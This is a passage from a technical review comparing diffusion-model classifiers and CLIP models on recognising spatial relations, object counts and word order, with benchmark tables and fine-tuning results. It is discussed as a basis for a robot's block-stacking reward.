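The goal caption "a red block on top of a blue block" helps the robot only if the score depends on whether the red block is on top of the blue one. In the detailed results of Jeong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 leads the CLIP models on spatial relations, but every version of Stable Diffusion trails the best CLIP models on counting.

### Position on existing benchmarks

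The table covers the larger position tests with two objects, plus one test of where an object sits in the frame. The VisMin figure is a text score, and the other tests show one picture at a time. The chance levels for SPEC are again inferred.

| Test | Guessing | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium | Five CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisMin, relations | 25% | 19% | 13% | 44% | 8% to 9% |
| SPEC, relative position | 25% | 30% | 29% | 43% | 28% to 30% |
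| SPEC, position in the frame | 11% | 15% | 12% | 24% | 12% to 14% |
| What'sUp, part A | 25% | 28% | 27% | 28% | 26% to 34% |
| What'sUp, part B | 25% | 27% | 28% | 37% | 24% to 31% |
| What'sUp, COCO photographs | 50% | 52% | 47% | 55% | 45% to 53% |
| What'sUp, GQA photographs | 50% | 47% | 53% | 56% | 47% to 55% |
| CLEVR, position | 50% | 49% | 51% | 59% | 50% to 54% |

A standard correction for guessing makes these rows comparable. If a is the accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing, then

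k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

is the share of items a scorer would have to know for certain if it guessed on all the others. For Stable Diffusion 3, k is 25% on VisMin, 24% on SPEC's relative position task, 18% on CLEVR, 16% on part B of What'sUp and 4% on part A. Even at its best, the model does only as well as a scorer that recognises the arrangement in a quarter of the items and guesses on the rest.

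The 35-point lead on VisMin exaggerates the difference between Stable Diffusion 3 and CLIP, because all five CLIP models score far below chance there. Random guessing would beat them by 16 points. The 13-point lead on SPEC is a fairer measure. A text score of 44% also doesn't directly measure accuracy on single choices, which would be about 66% if the two choices in each item were independent.

Part A of What'sUp is the closest of these tests to the block problem. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 28%, and its starting accuracy in other experiments in the same paper was 26.5% and 30%, all close to guessing. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 34%. When Jeong and colleagues fitted the timestep weights to a small labelled part of the data, Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose to 42%, which is still less than half but shows that an equally weighted average hides some of the information in its predictions.

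Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 score within a few percentage points of chance on most of these tests. Version 2.0 scored far higher than OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which uses the same text network, on colour pairs, but on SPEC's relative position task they score 29% and 28% respectively. Scoring images by denoising is therefore not enough to make a model sensitive to position.

Stable Diffusion 3 differs from version 2.0 in its architecture, training objective, training data, image size and text networks, which now include T5, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Generating good images doesn't guarantee accurate matching. FLUX, another recent generator with impressive output, scored 24% on VisMin relations and 35% on SPEC's relative position task. Both scores fall between those of the older Stable Diffusion versions and Stable Diffusion 3. The FLUX version tested was distilled, meaning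 it was trained to generate images in fewer steps, and Jeong and colleagues suspect that this harms scoring.

On CLEVR, the attention-based Discffusion method raised the position score from 49% to 70% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51% to 63% for version 2.0. On VisMin relations, it scored only 7% and 9%. The attention maps apparently respond to position in simple rendered scenes, but this doesn't carry over to richer pictures.

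### Left and right in new combinations

A scorer may recognise "left" for pairs of objects it has seen in that arrangement and fail on other pairs. Pearson and colleagues tested this with the same three models they used for colours: a diffusion classifier, CLIP and ViLT. Each picture shows two rendered solids of different shapes. The labels use only "left" and "right", because even people often can't tell which of two solids is further forward. For a cube to the left of a sphere, the hardest test offers five labels:

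- the right label, "cube left sphere"
- two labels that describe the reversed scene, "cube right sphere" and "sphere left cube"
- two randomly chosen labels

As in the colour test, random guessing scores 20%, and a scorer that recognises the shapes but not their arrangement scores about 33%. An easier test offers the right label and two others, and doesn't deliberately include reversed labels.

| Test | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion classifier |
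|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, new combinations, before fine-tuning | 68.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| Three labels, new combinations, after fine-tuning | 94.1% | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Five labels, new combinations, before fine-tuning | 25.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Five labels, new combinations, after fine-tuning | 34.8% | 25.5% | 38.3% |
| Five labels, trained combinations, after fine-tuning | 72.2% | 22.5% | 34.7% |

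After fine-tuning, the diffusion classifier was right 87.2% of the time on the easier test and 38.3% of the time when the reversed labels were included. About a tenth of its answers on the harder test were random labels. Among the rest, 43% were right, compared with the 33% expected from a scorer that only recognises shapes, so the classifier is at best slightly sensitive to the relation.

CLIP's 34.8% is an average over three fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the small gap between CLIP and the diffusion classifier on new combinations means little. The last row shows that CLIP learned the relations it was trained on fairly well and the diffusion classifier did not, so new combinations are only part of the classifier's problem.

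Pearson and colleagues trace CLIP's difficulty to its text vectors. They mapped the vectors for all the labels in two dimensions and found that labels naming the same two shapes sit close together. The vectors nearest to "cube left sphere", for example, belong to the three other labels for a cube and a sphere. Only one of these, "sphere right cube", describes the same arrangement, and the other two describe the opposite one. Fine-tuning left most of these clusters in place.

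This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Vectors that lie close together can still differ in a consistent direction, and a two-dimensional map can hide that difference. Koishigarina and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify an object's colour from CLIP vectors even when CLIP's own comparison failed. The explanation also applies less directly to the diffusion classifier, because Stable Diffusion receives the text network's output for every word instead of one vector for the whole caption.

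The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's pictures suggest another cause. The model drew a cylinder to the left of a cone whether the prompt specified left or right. Its training pictures had shown those shapes only in that arrangement, so it seems to have learned to link the pair with that layout and ignore the relation word. Fine-tuning the robot's scorer only on pictures of correct stacks could have the same effect. The network might learn that red goes above blue whenever both blocks appear, and then predict that arrangement even when the caption is reversed.

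### Counting on existing benchmarks

On counting, it helps to separate OpenAI's three CLIP models from the two OpenCLIP models:

| Test | Guessing | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium | OpenAI's CLIP models | OpenCLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | 11% | 20% | 23% | 18% | 25% to 30% | 42%, 47% |
| VisMin | 25% | 36% | 39% | 26% | 31% to 37% | 65%, 65% |
| EqBen (about 20 items) | 25% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 25% to 35% | 40%, 50% |
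| MMVP (about 15 items) | 25% | 33% | 13% | 13% | 0% to 13% | 40%, 60% |

These VisMin figures come from the full results of Jeong and colleagues. Their separate comparison with FLUX lists VisMin scores of 33%, 13% and 13% for the three versions of Stable Diffusion. Those scores are identical to the MMVP figures, so they were probably entered in the VisMin column by mistake.

The OpenCLIP models are clearly ahead on both of the larger tests, SPEC and VisMin. After correcting for guessing, the best OpenCLIP model scores about 40% on SPEC and 53% on VisMin. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores 13% and 19%, and Stable Diffusion 3 scores 8% and 1%. But the two older versions of Stable Diffusion score about the same as OpenAI's CLIP models on VisMin, so poor counting isn't specific to diffusion classifiers.

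Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 share a text network, but OpenCLIP scores 65% on VisMin counting and 42% on SPEC, while Stable Diffusion scores 39% and 23%. The text network evidently passes on enough information about number for OpenCLIP to use, so most of the gap must arise in the denoising network or in the way the score averages that network's errors.

Stable Diffusion 3 gets about nine in ten questions right for both counting and position on pictures that it generated itself. Its low scores on other pictures therefore can't come from a complete lack of either concept.

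One possible reason for the difference is that a wrong number changes the best guess less than a wrong relation does. If a picture is divided into ten rows and the noise is so heavy that no block is visible, the best guess for each row is the probability that it contains a block.

- **A wrong number.** The picture has three identical blocks in random rows. The caption "three blocks" gives a guess of 0.3 for every row, and "two blocks" gives 0.2. The wrong caption is off by 0.1 in all ten rows, which raises the expected squared error by 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. The error under the right caption is 2.1, so this is an increase of about 5%.
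- **A wrong relation.** The picture has a red block in one row and a blue block somewhere below it. The right caption makes red more probable near the top and blue more probable near the bottom, and the reversed caption does the opposite. The expected error rises from 1.72 to 2.04, or about 19%.

Even a perfect denoiser would therefore get a weaker signal from the number in this example. Under light noise, the blocks are already visible, so neither caption adds much. A real network might behave differently, and older versions of Stable Diffusion show that it can miss the relation altogether. But the example shows why a network that can draw three blocks may still produce a weak score for the word "three".

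### What training data teaches a generator

Research on why image generators misplace and miscount objects suggests further possible causes for the results above. It can't confirm them, because it measures what a model draws rather than how it scores an existing picture.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, examined captions from LAION-2B, a collection of image–text pairs used to train many diffusion models. They picked out captions with number words, took a 5% sample, and had a language model discard numbers that didn't count physical objects, such as prices, dates and "iPhone 5". Stable Diffusion 3 was better at drawing the right number of objects when that number appeared more often in these captions. Position words also vary widely in frequency, with "in front of" appearing more than ten times as often as "left of" or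 "right of".

Rare words may cause a model's errors, but large numbers are also harder to draw because they put more objects in the scene. To separate these causes, Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, a set of rendered scenes, and trained small diffusion models on it from scratch. One part varies the colours of a sphere and a cube. Another places a sphere at one of ten angles around a brown sphere. The counting part shows between one and ten spheres. The models received each colour, angle or number as a simple code instead of a sentence, so misunderstood captions can't explain their failures.

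The results don't support rarity as the main cause. With 2,000 to 100,000 training pictures, the models got more than 90% of the colours and angles right, even when some were several times as common as others. Counting accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, because the models had memorised them. It dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000, when there were too many pictures to memorise but too few to learn the general rule, and recovered at 100,000. Making some numbers rarer had little effect on this pattern.

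Scene complexity mattered more. With 10,000 training pictures, adding objects to the colour and angle scenes also lowered accuracy, though less than for counting. Confining each sphere to its own region of the picture made counting much more accurate. The models therefore seem to have trouble distinguishing many similar objects when they can appear anywhere in the picture.

With 10,000 training pictures, counting accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. For one of the two model types, that loss is the noise-prediction error, so a model can get better at predicting noise on average while getting worse at drawing the right number of objects. This makes the average error a poor indicator of counting accuracy. The matching score depends on how the error differs between captions, which the researchers did not measure.

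Jeong and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 SPEC pictures for each task. The training loss fell for both tasks, but the model became more accurate at drawing spatial relations and less accurate at drawing the right number of objects. Fine-tuning a scorer on a small set of labelled pictures might therefore help it check the order of the blocks but make it worse at checking how many there are.

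Models also struggle with spatial relations when they have to combine familiar parts in a new way. The researchers left some combinations out of training, such as a red sphere at a particular angle, but included other pictures of red spheres and other pictures with that angle. The more combinations they left out, the less accurate the models became on the missing ones. Accuracy fell least for colours and most for spatial relations. Wrong counts were usually off by one, whereas wrong angles were scattered around the whole circle.

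This order helps reconcile the benchmark results with those of Pearson and colleagues. Relations are easier than numbers for a model that has seen enough examples of the same combinations, but they transfer poorly to new ones. A robot's goal may involve either familiar or new combinations. Red and blue blocks are common in pictures, but hardly any training picture shows "a mug under a keyboard".

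### From the relation word to the picture

MOSAIC's models received codes instead of real captions, so they can't show what happens to words like "on top of". Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied this in small models trained to draw two shapes in one of eight arrangements. Some models used T5 or CLIP to encode the caption. Others assigned each word a fixed random vector, with or without a signal for the word's position in the caption.

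With random vectors, the model needed a signal for word order to draw spatial relations reliably. Without it, the model drew the right shapes 86% of the time but the right relation only 21% of the time. It could not distinguish a caption from its reversed version, since both contain the same words. Adding the signal raised relation accuracy to 84%.

In this more successful model, the relation reaches the picture in two stages:

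1. One attention head, a small component that moves information from words to positions in the picture, reads the relation word. For "above", it marks the upper part of the canvas as the place for the first object. It does this from the very first denoising step, before any object is visible.
2. A later head reads the shape word and draws that shape in the marked region.

Switching off the first head's access to the relation word cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Switching off other heads had hardly any effect.

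The models with T5 reached similar accuracy in a different way. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, and the denoising network takes the relation mainly from the vector for the second shape word. Hiding the relation word made little difference. Hiding the second shape word greatly reduced relation accuracy, but it also reduced shape accuracy, so that test alone is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by changing only the part of the second shape word's vector that encoded "lower left" so that it encoded "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

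Packing the relation into another word makes it fragile. The table shows what happened when the researchers added "the" before the second object, as in "square is above the triangle", a format the models had not seen in training:

| Text encoder | Right relation, training format | Right relation, with "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
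| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

With T5, the extra word shifted the second shape's vector in a direction the model treated as a different relation. Colours and shapes stayed correct, and the share of objects that combined them correctly rose slightly. CLIP also stores the relation mainly in the second shape word, but the small change in wording didn't harm it, so this kind of storage isn't always fragile.

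These models learned from only 10,000 simple pictures with captions in a narrow format. A model trained on billions of varied captions has seen "the" in many positions and should cope better. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized image generator, and found that it had any success at drawing both the objects and their relation for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For its best prompt, about a dog to the left of a human, the relation word carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some, so the larger model seems to combine both routes.

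Wang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may be the main bottleneck for spatial relations in practice, but results in *CCG Diffusion* (2026) give less support to that view. The paper describes a method that guides a generator's attention towards the layout in the prompt. Removing the part of the method that handles spatial relations substantially lowered the spatial scores of two generators, including the one with the stronger text encoder. Evidently, spatial accuracy also depends on the denoising network, even when the caption is encoded well.

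The counting part of the method helped less. Removing it caused a small drop with Stable Diffusion and no significant drop with the other generator. *CCG Diffusion* notes that dividing the attention for a noun into three regions doesn't guarantee three objects, and that changing the number of objects alters a picture's structure more than moving them does.

The effect of "the" suggests a simple test of the robot's score using two wordings of the same goal, such as "a red block on top of a blue block" and "the red block is on top of the blue block." A reliable score should rank the correct and swapped scenes the same way under both. If the ranking changes with the wording, the score depends on something other than the arrangement.

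## Word order and who does what to whom

Suppose a picture shows a dog chasing a cat. "The cat chases the dog" and "chases cat the the dog" are both wrong captions, but they test different abilities. The first, a swap, is a sensible sentence about a different event, so a scorer can reject it only by using the picture. The second, a scramble, isn't a sentence, so a program that judges grammar can reject it without the picture. The robot's reward only has to compare sensible captions, so it depends on the ability that swaps test. Scrambles are still useful for finding out how much a caption's word order affects the score.

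### Sensible swaps on Winoground

Each Winoground item has two captions that differ by a swap of words, and its text score requires the model to match each photograph to its own caption. The items fall into three types. Object swaps exchange noun phrases, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, as in "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". The remaining items exchange words of both kinds, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire".

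In 2023, Li and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with two contrastive models. Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025:

| Swap type | Items | SD 2.0 (2023) | SD 2.0 (2025) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (2023) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (2025) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | 46.1% | 39% | 39.0% | 40% | 27.0% |
| Relation | 233 | 29.2% | 30% | 26.6% | 27% | 25.8% |
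| Both | 26 | 80.8% | 54% | 57.7% | 58% | 57.7% |
| All | 400 | 38.5% | 36% | 33.0% | 34% | 28.2% |

The diffusion classifier led on every type of swap in 2023, but by 2025 it had lost most of its lead over OpenCLIP. The remaining two-point lead is well within sampling error and may be even smaller, because the 2025 scores for the three types combine to about 35% for Stable Diffusion 2.0, not 36%.

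Using 30 noise draws per caption instead of 1,000 probably explains part of the change. With the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1, Krojer and colleagues got 32.3% with 10 draws and 37.5% with 250.

Even the 2023 lead over OpenCLIP was only 22 items. If there were 140 items that only one of the two models got right, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about once in 13 tries. The 80.8% for items that swap both kinds of words is also less impressive than it looks, because it is 21 correct answers out of 26. OpenAI's small CLIP ViT-B/32 also scored 81% on these items in the 2025 tests.

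The diffusion models' advantage over CLIP is most consistent on relation swaps. In 2025, the three versions of Stable Diffusion scored 30% to 33% on them, and the five CLIP models scored 21% to 27%. With 233 items, a score of 33% has a 95% interval from about 27% to 39%, so the best diffusion results are probably slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. On object swaps, which include most reversals of who does what to whom, the diffusion models scored 33% to 39% and the CLIP models 28% to 40%.

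Li and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier is better at connecting the caption's concepts with the picture. It uses the same text network as OpenCLIP, so that network can't explain the 2023 gap. But Stable Diffusion, unlike OpenCLIP, processes the caption word by word, and in the 2025 tests it had 512-pixel images, compared with 224-pixel images for OpenCLIP. Some Winoground items depend on small details in the photographs, so the larger images alone could help it get a few more items right.

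Krojer and colleagues tested whether a diffusion classifier understands captions in its own way, in which case it should get some items right that other models miss. They compared its correct answers on three datasets with those of CLIP and BLIP, a vision-language model, and found no evidence of this. They suspect that the text network, which Stable Diffusion takes from a CLIP-type model, largely determines which items the classifier can solve.

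### Reversed roles in one picture

ARO's relation task pairs each picture with a true caption, such as "the man is wearing the shirt", and the same caption with the roles reversed. Random guessing scores 50%. Jeong and colleagues report 48% to 52% for the three versions of Stable Diffusion and 50% to 53% for the five CLIP models, so neither type of model does noticeably better than guessing.

The models can do better when the wrong caption uses a different relation word. In SugarCrepe's relation category, which replaces the relation instead of reversing the roles, Stable Diffusion scored 58% to 68% and the CLIP models scored 65% to 73%. Clues in the wording may explain some of that accuracy, but the results fit the idea that matching scores are more sensitive to which relation the caption names than to who is on each side of it.

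ARO's reversed captions pose another problem for a diffusion model because they describe scenes that hardly any training picture shows, such as "the shirt is wearing the man." The network may still predict a man in a shirt, which would make the noise-prediction error about the same under both captions. The two block captions don't have this problem, so a score of 50% on ARO doesn't prove that the block test will fail, although the weak Winoground results give little reason for optimism.

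### Scrambled captions

Guessing scores 20% on ARO's order task. With photographs from COCO, ranking captions by noise-prediction error identified the true caption among the scrambled ones 16% to 25% of the time, compared with 33% to 52% for the CLIP models.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the diffusion models ignore word order, because a scrambled caption may suggest almost the same picture as the true one. "Water the on duck a" still suggests a duck on water. When the words alone nearly determine the scene, even an ideal denoiser would gain little from the right order. It would gain much more from the right order in the block captions, where the same words describe two quite different scenes.

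Comparing models that share a text network helps to locate where the information about order gets lost. The last column shows Discffusion, which scores captions by the strength of the attention between the picture and the words:

| Text network | Contrastive model | Diffusion model, noise-prediction error | Diffusion model, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (SD 1.5) | 47% | 23% | 72% |
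| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (SD 2.0) | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| Several, including T5 (SD 3 medium) | – | 16% | 17% |

The text network of CLIP ViT-L/14 must pass on some information about word order, or the contrastive model couldn't score 47%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this information also reaches the attention layers, which can distinguish true captions from scrambled ones 72% of the time, but it hardly affects the average noise-prediction error. The two older versions therefore seem to lose this information after the text network, either in how the denoiser uses the caption or in how the score averages the denoiser's errors.

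But Discffusion's 72% may not depend much on the picture. A scrambled caption could produce unusual word vectors that attract less attention in any image, which would make it easy to reject. Winoground checks for this, because a method that prefers the same caption regardless of the image fails the item. Discffusion scored 20% on Winoground with Stable Diffusion 1.5, below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 32% for the noise-prediction error. With version 2.0, it scored 30%, against 36% for the noise-prediction error. Its 62% on ARO relations with version 1.5, the best result on that task, could also come partly from the wording, since many reversed captions sound odd.

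A high score on scrambles is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can handle swaps. Running the order task with unrelated photographs would show whether Discffusion is matching captions to pictures or just detecting bad grammar.

### Trying a stronger text network

Li and colleagues expected diffusion models with T5 to be better classifiers than Stable Diffusion 2.0, because the latter's CLIP-type text network has only seen image captions. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) cites several earlier studies that identify the text network as the main bottleneck for composition in contrastive models.

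*SelfEval* (2023) compares four diffusion models, two with CLIP-type text networks and two with T5. In each pair, one model works directly on pixels and the other on a compressed image. The two pixel models give the cleaner comparison because they trained on the same data for the same number of steps, although they differ in design and size (4.2 billion parameters for the CLIP version and 7.5 billion for the T5 version). The compressed-image model with the CLIP-type network used different training data.

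The method estimates the probability of the picture more directly than the noise-prediction error does:

1. It adds noise to the real picture in 100 steps and stores each version.
2. It starts from the noisiest version and has the model remove the noise step by step, using the caption.
3. At each step, it calculates how probable the stored version is, given the model's output so far.
4. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and repeats the process for 10 noise samples.

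The table gives the Winoground results. The last row uses the method of Li and colleagues on the same model as the row above it:

| Diffusion model | Text network | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| Pixels | T5 | 28.25% | 12.0% |
| Compressed image | T5 | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Compressed image | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 22.75% | 7.25% |
| Compressed image, noise-prediction error | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 34.0% | 0% |

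For the pixel models, the T5 version's text score is 11.25 percentage points (45 items) higher than the CLIP version's, which is too large a difference to be sampling error. But the CLIP version scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably favoured the same caption for both photographs on many items. The T5 version's interval runs from about 24% to 33%, which includes the guessing rate, so it may have avoided that bias without being much better at recognising who does what.

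The scoring method matters as much as the text network here. Switching from the noise-prediction error to SelfEval's method lowered the compressed-image model's text score by the same 11.25 points and raised its image score slightly. Every image score in the table is still below chance.

*SelfEval* also includes six tasks with a single picture, each tested on three random samples of 1,000 examples. Models with T5 usually scored higher than those with CLIP, but by no more than about three points on the five tasks with published scores. On attribute binding, where guessing scores 50%, the pixel model scored 53.3% with T5 and 50.4% with CLIP. On colour, all four diffusion models scored between 28% and 35%, where guessing scores 25% and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 85%. The method is too inaccurate on colour to give a precise comparison of text networks on harder tasks.

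People saw a much larger difference in the images these models generated. On attribute-binding prompts, they preferred the T5 pixel model's image 117 times and the CLIP version's 24 times. A stronger text network may therefore help a model generate the right arrangement without improving its matching score as much.

*SelfEval* reports that the diffusion models with CLIP-type text networks did worse on scrambled captions than those with T5, and attributes this to CLIP treating text as a bag of words. But in the paper's own tests, the contrastive model CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the true caption 51% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One of the diffusion models uses CLIP ViT-L/14's text network, so that network can't have discarded all information about word order.

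Stable Diffusion 3 is the clearest evidence that adding T5 alone is not enough to make the standard score reliable. In the 2025 tests, it scored 34% on Winoground, 48% on ARO relations and 16% on COCO scrambles. The standard score weights all timesteps equally, which may understate what the model can do, as it did for colours on CLEVR.

### Fine-tuning on swapped captions

Ordinary diffusion training uses only captions that match their pictures, so it never directly penalises the network for giving a swapped caption as low an error as the true one. Krojer and colleagues added such a penalty. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 109,000 captioned photographs from COCO, adding small trainable layers where the network reads the text and leaving the rest unchanged. For each true caption, they used a version with two words of the same kind swapped, so "Men keep watch on a herd of goats" became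 "Goats keep watch on a herd of men". They also used wrong pictures that CLIP rated as similar to the right one.

Simply rewarding a high error under the wrong caption would be dangerous, because the error has no upper limit and the network could keep earning more by predicting nonsense. Krojer and colleagues therefore limited the reward. Their loss can be written as

L = E(right) − min(E(wrong), λ · E(right))

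where λ sets the limit. They used λ = 1, which turns the loss for a single example into

L = max(0, E(right) − E(wrong))

Suppose the right caption has an error of 0.100. If the swapped caption has an error of 0.098, the loss is 0.002, and training raises the swapped caption's error relative to the right caption's. If the swapped caption's error is 0.104, the loss is zero, and raising that error further gains nothing. The penalty therefore corrects wrong rankings but doesn't enforce a clear margin, which would protect the ranking from noise in the draws.

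When Krojer and colleagues removed the limit, accuracy on COCO scrambles rose to 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the best limited version. At the same checkpoint, accuracy on photographs of pets fell from 60.9% to 53.2%. Soon afterwards, before finishing one pass through the training set, the model fell to chance on every task. It may have briefly done well on scrambles simply by making bad predictions whenever a caption sounded unnatural.

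With the limit and the full mix of wrong captions and pictures, the fine-tuned model improved on most tests. With 250 draws, its score rose from 37.5% to 39.5% on Winoground text, from 50.0% to 52.3% on ARO relations and from 23.5% to 34.4% on COCO scrambles. Its score for left and right on CLEVR rose from 43.9% to 47.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

A second comparison, with only 10 draws, shows how much the wrong captions contributed:

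| Test | Before | True captions only | With swapped captions | With all wrong captions and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 32.3% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| ARO, relations | 49.8% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| ARO, COCO scrambles | 24.8% | 33.6% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| ARO, Flickr scrambles | 31.6% | 42.9% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| CLEVR, average | 65.7% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 67.0% |

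Most of the improvement came from further training on true captions. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to COCO's captions being cleaner than the web data the model was first trained on. Adding swapped captions raised scores by another one or two points on scrambles and CLEVR, but scores fell slightly on Winoground and did not improve on ARO relations, the two tests that most resemble the swaps used in training.

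They also checked whether fine-tuning improved the model's drawings. They took 104 prompts from DrawBench, a collection of difficult image descriptions, and had the original and fine-tuned models draw each one twice. One of the researchers then judged which picture fitted the prompt better, without knowing which model had made which. The fine-tuned model won 60 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 115, a split that chance alone would rarely produce.

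That result doesn't show that the wrong captions helped, because the original model had no extra training. Against a model fine-tuned only on true captions, the version with wrong captions and pictures won 50 comparisons and lost 38, which could easily be chance. The only judge was one of the paper's authors, so the comparisons are weak evidence for small differences, even though the models' names were hidden.

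### Using other captions in the batch

SoftREPA, a later method introduced in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025), trains a diffusion model to choose the right caption from a batch. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds fewer than a million trainable parameters. These form "soft tokens", artificial words that are placed before the caption's representation inside the network and vary with the layer and timestep.

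For each picture, the program calculates the error under its own caption and under the other captions in the batch, using the same noise and timestep. It then converts every error into a value between 0 and 1:

l = exp(−E / τ)

where τ depends on the timestep. The training loss for the picture is

L = −log( exp(l of the right caption) / sum of exp(l) over all captions )

Like the clipped loss, the conversion limits the reward for increasing the wrong caption's error, but it does so differently. When the two captions have equal values, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the right caption's value reached 1 and the wrong one's reached 0, the loss would be 0.31. Once the wrong caption's value is close to 0, increasing its error further barely lowers the loss.

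Lee, Cha and colleagues tested SoftREPA on GenEval, which checks generated pictures for the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. These are the shares of correct pictures for Stable Diffusion 3:

| GenEval task | Before | With SoftREPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Position | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Counting | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Average of all six tasks | 0.68 | 0.70 |

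Counting scores dropped by almost half, which the average doesn't show. Drawings improved in colour assignment and position, both of which matter for the blocks, but GenEval doesn't test whether the noise-prediction error became a better way to choose between swapped captions.

There is also reason to doubt that SoftREPA would make the score sensitive to swaps. Its wrong captions come from other pictures, so a model can usually reject them without using word order. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary contrastive training. A natural next experiment would be to combine SoftREPA's loss with the swapped captions of Krojer and colleagues.

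Swapped captions introduce a difficulty of their own. Goats rarely keep watch over men, so a model can learn to reject the wrong caption because it is implausible. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-CLIP*, address this for contrastive models by comparing the same two captions on two pictures. They define the margin of a picture as

m(picture) = score of the right caption − score of the wrong caption

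and train the model to give a larger margin on the picture that belongs with the right caption than on an unrelated one. If a model prefers the plausible caption by 0.03 on every picture, the two margins are equal and the preference earns nothing. Only a preference that changes with the picture reduces this part of the loss.

Wei and colleagues' method corrected some attribute-binding errors but introduced new spatial errors. Much of the improvement on word order came from the method's simplest part, a linear transformation of CLIP's caption vector, which again suggests that the vector already contained information the usual comparison didn't use.

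The same margin would work with a diffusion model's matching scores. For the robot, the second picture should be the swapped scene, because only that forces the margin to depend on which block is on top. An unrelated photograph can show only whether the preference depends on the picture at all.

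## How image style and noise level change the result

Stable Diffusion 3 is much better than its predecessors at drawing arrangements, but it is often worse at recognising them. Given prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", it drew a clearly correct picture in 28% of attempts, compared with 5% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and under 2% for version 1.5. But on the recognition tasks of Jeong and colleagues, it scored slightly lower on average than the older versions. The gap was far wider on unaltered photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, where Fathi and colleagues measured 91% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 42% for Stable Diffusion 3.

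The newest version does not do best, although it should if a model that can draw an arrangement can also recognise it. Jeong and colleagues tested two possible explanations. The benchmark pictures may look too different from the ones the model draws, or giving every noise level equal weight in the average may work poorly for this model.

### A test made from the models' own pictures

To separate the effect of image style from the difficulty of the task, Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench in four steps:

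1. They took GenEval's prompts, which combine 80 everyday objects with colours, numbers and positions.
2. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 each drew four pictures per prompt, using strong classifier-free guidance.
3. Three annotators marked every picture as good, ambiguous or wrong. A picture counted as correct only if all three marked it as good.
4. The prompt that produced a picture became its right caption. The wrong captions changed the object, colour, number or position.

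The diffusion classifier has to pick the prompt used to generate the image from a set of alternatives. A test is in-domain if the classifier uses the same model that generated the image, and cross-domain if it uses another version.

| Task | Captions per picture | Correct pictures, SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | 271 of 320 | 271 of 320 | 314 of 320 |
| Two objects | 101 | 105 of 396 | 129 of 396 | 306 of 396 |
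| Colour of one object | 10 | 219 of 376 | 263 of 376 | 314 of 376 |
| Colours of two objects | up to 100 | 18 of 400 | 36 of 400 | 252 of 400 |
| Position | 4 | 6 of 400 | 19 of 400 | 113 of 400 |
| Counting | 4 | 98 of 320 | 111 of 320 | 230 of 320 |

The position task is close to the block problem, because all four captions name the same two objects and only the relation changes. The two-colour task is less close, because only one of up to 99 wrong captions swaps the two colours, and most of the others name a colour that isn't in the picture.

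### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

The next table shows accuracy on the correct pictures. The last two columns show other models' accuracy on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.

| Task | SD 3 on its own | SD 3 on SD 2.0's | SD 3 on SD 1.5's | SD 2.0 on SD 3's | Best CLIP model on SD 3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 100% | 87% | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| Two objects | 98% | 63% | 57% | 92% | 98% |
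| Colour of one object | 98% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 96% |
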